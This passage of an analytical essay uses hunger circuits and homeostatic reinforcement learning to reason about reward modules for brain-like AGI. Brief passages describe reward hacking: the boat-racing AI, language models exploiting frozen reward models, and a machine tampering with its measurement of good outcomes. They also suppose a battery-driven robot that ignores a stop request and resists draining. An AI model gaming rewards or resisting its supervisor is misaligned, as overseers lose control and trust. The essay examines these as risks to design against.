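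If Lowell is right about hunger, a learned prediction can produce a reward before any food arrives. The rule that issues the reward may be fixed, but what triggers it depends partly on the animal's own predictions. In a machine, this would be a weakness, because a learner that could raise its own predictions could reward itself without accomplishing anything. Byrnes argues that the brain limits this by training the predictors only on corrections from the Steering Subsystem, so people cannot simply decide to expect something good. How well this works depends on how reliable the corrections are.

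Songbirds even learn the standard by which they reward themselves. Asterisk describes how a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song. The bird is born with the urge to copy a song but learns which song to copy. When it sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals.

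### What plasticity does to the case for a fixed module

Researchers who stress hypothalamic plasticity are right that the hypothalamus is not literally hardwired. Byrnes agrees. He calls it hardwired only to a first approximation and expects it to contain many rules for rewiring itself in particular situations.

Chen and Macosko likewise cite the experiment in which leptin rewired the feeding circuits of *ob/ob* mice as an example of the Steering Subsystem changing the strength of a drive. A critic could cite the same experiment as evidence that the subsystem is not fixed. The disagreement is about what to call the change, not about the data.

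Researchers have also observed a great variety of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but the claims that these types encode a reward function and that plasticity there only updates variables are arguments. Asterisk, which favours Byrnes's theory, describes its details as far from validated.

Byrnes's reply defends his account of the brain reasonably well, but it should be less reassuring to an engineer, because a module with a million fixed rules and one adjustable target could still come to steer toward a different goal.

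### Rewards that depend on need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, show mathematically how a fixed rule can issue rewards that vary with the state of the body. They define drive as the distance between the body's state and its target, and reward as the fall in drive. In a simple version with one variable and squared distance:

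drive = (target − state)²

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the target is 100 and a meal adds 5.

| State before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 95 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 25 | −25 |

The same meal is less rewarding as the animal fills up, and eating past the target is punishing. If the target moved from 100 to 110, a meal eaten at 100 would bring a reward of 75 instead of a punishment of 25.

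When an animal has several needs, Keramati and Gutkin raise each deviation to a power, add the results, and take a root of the total. For suitable powers, a large deviation in one variable reduces the reward for correcting another, so a very thirsty animal gets less reward from food.

They also prove that an agent that collects as much reward as possible will keep its body as close as possible to the target over time, provided it values early rewards more than late ones. For example, suppose one animal goes from 90 to 95 to 100, gaining 75 and then 25. Another starves itself from 90 to 70 and then eats its way to 100, so it loses 800 and then gains 900. If early and late rewards count equally, both animals total 100. If rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step, the steady animal gets 75 + 22.5 = 97.5 and the other gets −800 + 810 = 10.

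A system with a fixed target can learn to anticipate disturbances. In an older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the cooling almost disappeared. When the cue then came without alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents learned to do the same even though their target temperature never changed.

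### The error a sweetener causes

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that, because digestion is slow, the brain uses taste and smell to estimate the food's effect and calculates the reward from that estimate. If a hungry animal at 90 tastes a sweetener and expects it to add 5, the predicted reward is 75. The sweetener actually adds 0, so the animal's drive stays at 100 and the true reward is 0.

If the animal corrects its estimate by a fraction of 0.3, as in the earlier calorie example, it will expect the next taste to add 3.5. The predicted reward then falls to 100 − 6.5² = 57.75. The target and the formula have not changed. The animal has learned how much the sweet taste adds, and it can separately learn which actions lead to the taste. The original estimate could have come from experience or evolution.

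Keramati and Gutkin point out that their proof holds only if the estimates are unbiased. An agent with a perfect target but a bad estimate can harm itself while collecting what it calculates as reward.

The theory also explains why thirsty animals in an older experiment learned to press a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. Without a taste, the estimate is zero and there is nothing to reinforce. But mice do learn to prefer a flavour when sugar enters their stomachs through a tube, so the brain must also learn from gut signals. The theory can allow for this if those signals correct the estimate attached to the flavour, though that needs a mechanism beyond the basic reward formula.

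Later work has extended the framework. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* proposes how the brain might adjust learned values to the body's state, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the framework to artificial agents. The rule can generate realistic behaviour in these models, but that does not show that the hypothalamus stores a target as a number.

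### Three designs for the module

A designer could fix the whole module, fix its rules but let a few variables change within limits, or train the module itself.

| Design | Biological precedent | Benefit | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly fixed | A mouse's inborn flight from an expanding dark shape overhead | Works from the start, and designers can inspect its rules | The learner exploits a mistake that the module cannot correct |
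| Fixed rules, a few bounded variables | Stronger inputs to AgRP neurons after a fast | Adjusts to circumstances without rewriting its rules | A false signal shifts a variable, which then stays there |
| Itself trained | A songbird's memory of its tutor's song | Can apply standards that nobody knows how to write down | Learns the wrong standard, or one that the learner has influenced |

Fixed rules can fail when the world changes. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which migrate according to day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the animals arrive at the wrong time. Rules can also be wrong from the start. In a boat-racing game, an AI learned to circle endlessly, collecting power-ups, because this scored more points than finishing the race.

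Bounded variables would let a module adapt, but the hunger circuit shows how adaptation can go wrong. In mice, briefly stimulating the TRH neurons that excite AgRP neurons strengthened the connection between them for a long time, and the mice gained weight although they did not need food. An engineer would need to set limits on each variable, but a variable can do harm within its limits, so the engineer would also need to protect the signals that change it and specify when it should return to its earlier value.

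The trained design is already in use. Chen and Macosko describe how developers adjust large language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the language model's answers, developers train a second model to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as rewards. Developers commonly freeze this reward model during a round of training and can retrain it on new comparisons before the next. While it is frozen, the language model can exploit its mistakes, much as the racing AI exploited its score. Retraining can correct those mistakes, but it can also train the reward model to favour answers that merely please the people judging them.

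Chen and Macosko suggest that such systems are hard to align with human intentions because they lack the many opposing drives that animals evolved. They did not test this idea in an AI system. It is unclear why more drives would make a machine safer, since each one is another rule that a designer could get wrong.

The second design, with as few variables as possible, seems the most useful starting point for a brain-like AGI. The designers of a wholly fixed module would have to foresee every circumstance, while a trained module would need a separate standard for judging whether it had learned the right thing.

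### Should a machine have hunger?

Byrnes doubts that engineers should copy homeostatic drives at all. His example is a robot that wants to recharge its battery as an end in itself. Once robots are powerful and intelligent, he would rather their only basic motive be something like doing what a supervisor wants or acting ethically. Such a robot could still recharge, but only because it needed power for its task.

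Keramati and Gutkin's formula shows why the difference matters. If a robot's battery is at 90 and the target is 100, adding 5 units of charge produces a reward of 75, even if the supervisor has asked the robot to stop. One advantage of this drive over a drive to increase a bank balance is that it is satisfied at 100. But the robot might still resist anyone who tried to drain its battery.

Byrnes is more open to rules that rewire a machine in specific situations, though he could not think of a useful example.

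### From mice to machines

The mouse experiments are more useful as examples of how a controller, its predictors and its sensors can fail together than as evidence for or against a fixed steering module. Even if the hypothalamus never learned, a fixed module could still be unsafe in a machine, because an animal's goals suit the animal and its ancestors' surroundings. Engineers could also build a module that doesn't learn, however much the hypothalamus does.

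The analogy may not apply to current AI systems. Byrnes argues that large language models get most of their abilities by imitating text, and that their behaviour is a poor guide to machines that learn mainly from rewards. Training them on human feedback is reinforcement learning, though, so the two kinds of system overlap somewhat. According to Asterisk, if language models are enough for AGI, Byrnes's model of the brain would have little to contribute to AI safety.

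Hunger is also an unusually easy case, because a mouse's gut can correct a wrong prediction of calories within minutes and the mouse has little opportunity to tamper with the sensors. A machine meant to act ethically would need a similar check on whether its actions had been good for people. No sensor measures that directly, the consequences may take years to appear, and it might be easier for a capable machine to influence the measurement than to do the good it was meant to measure.
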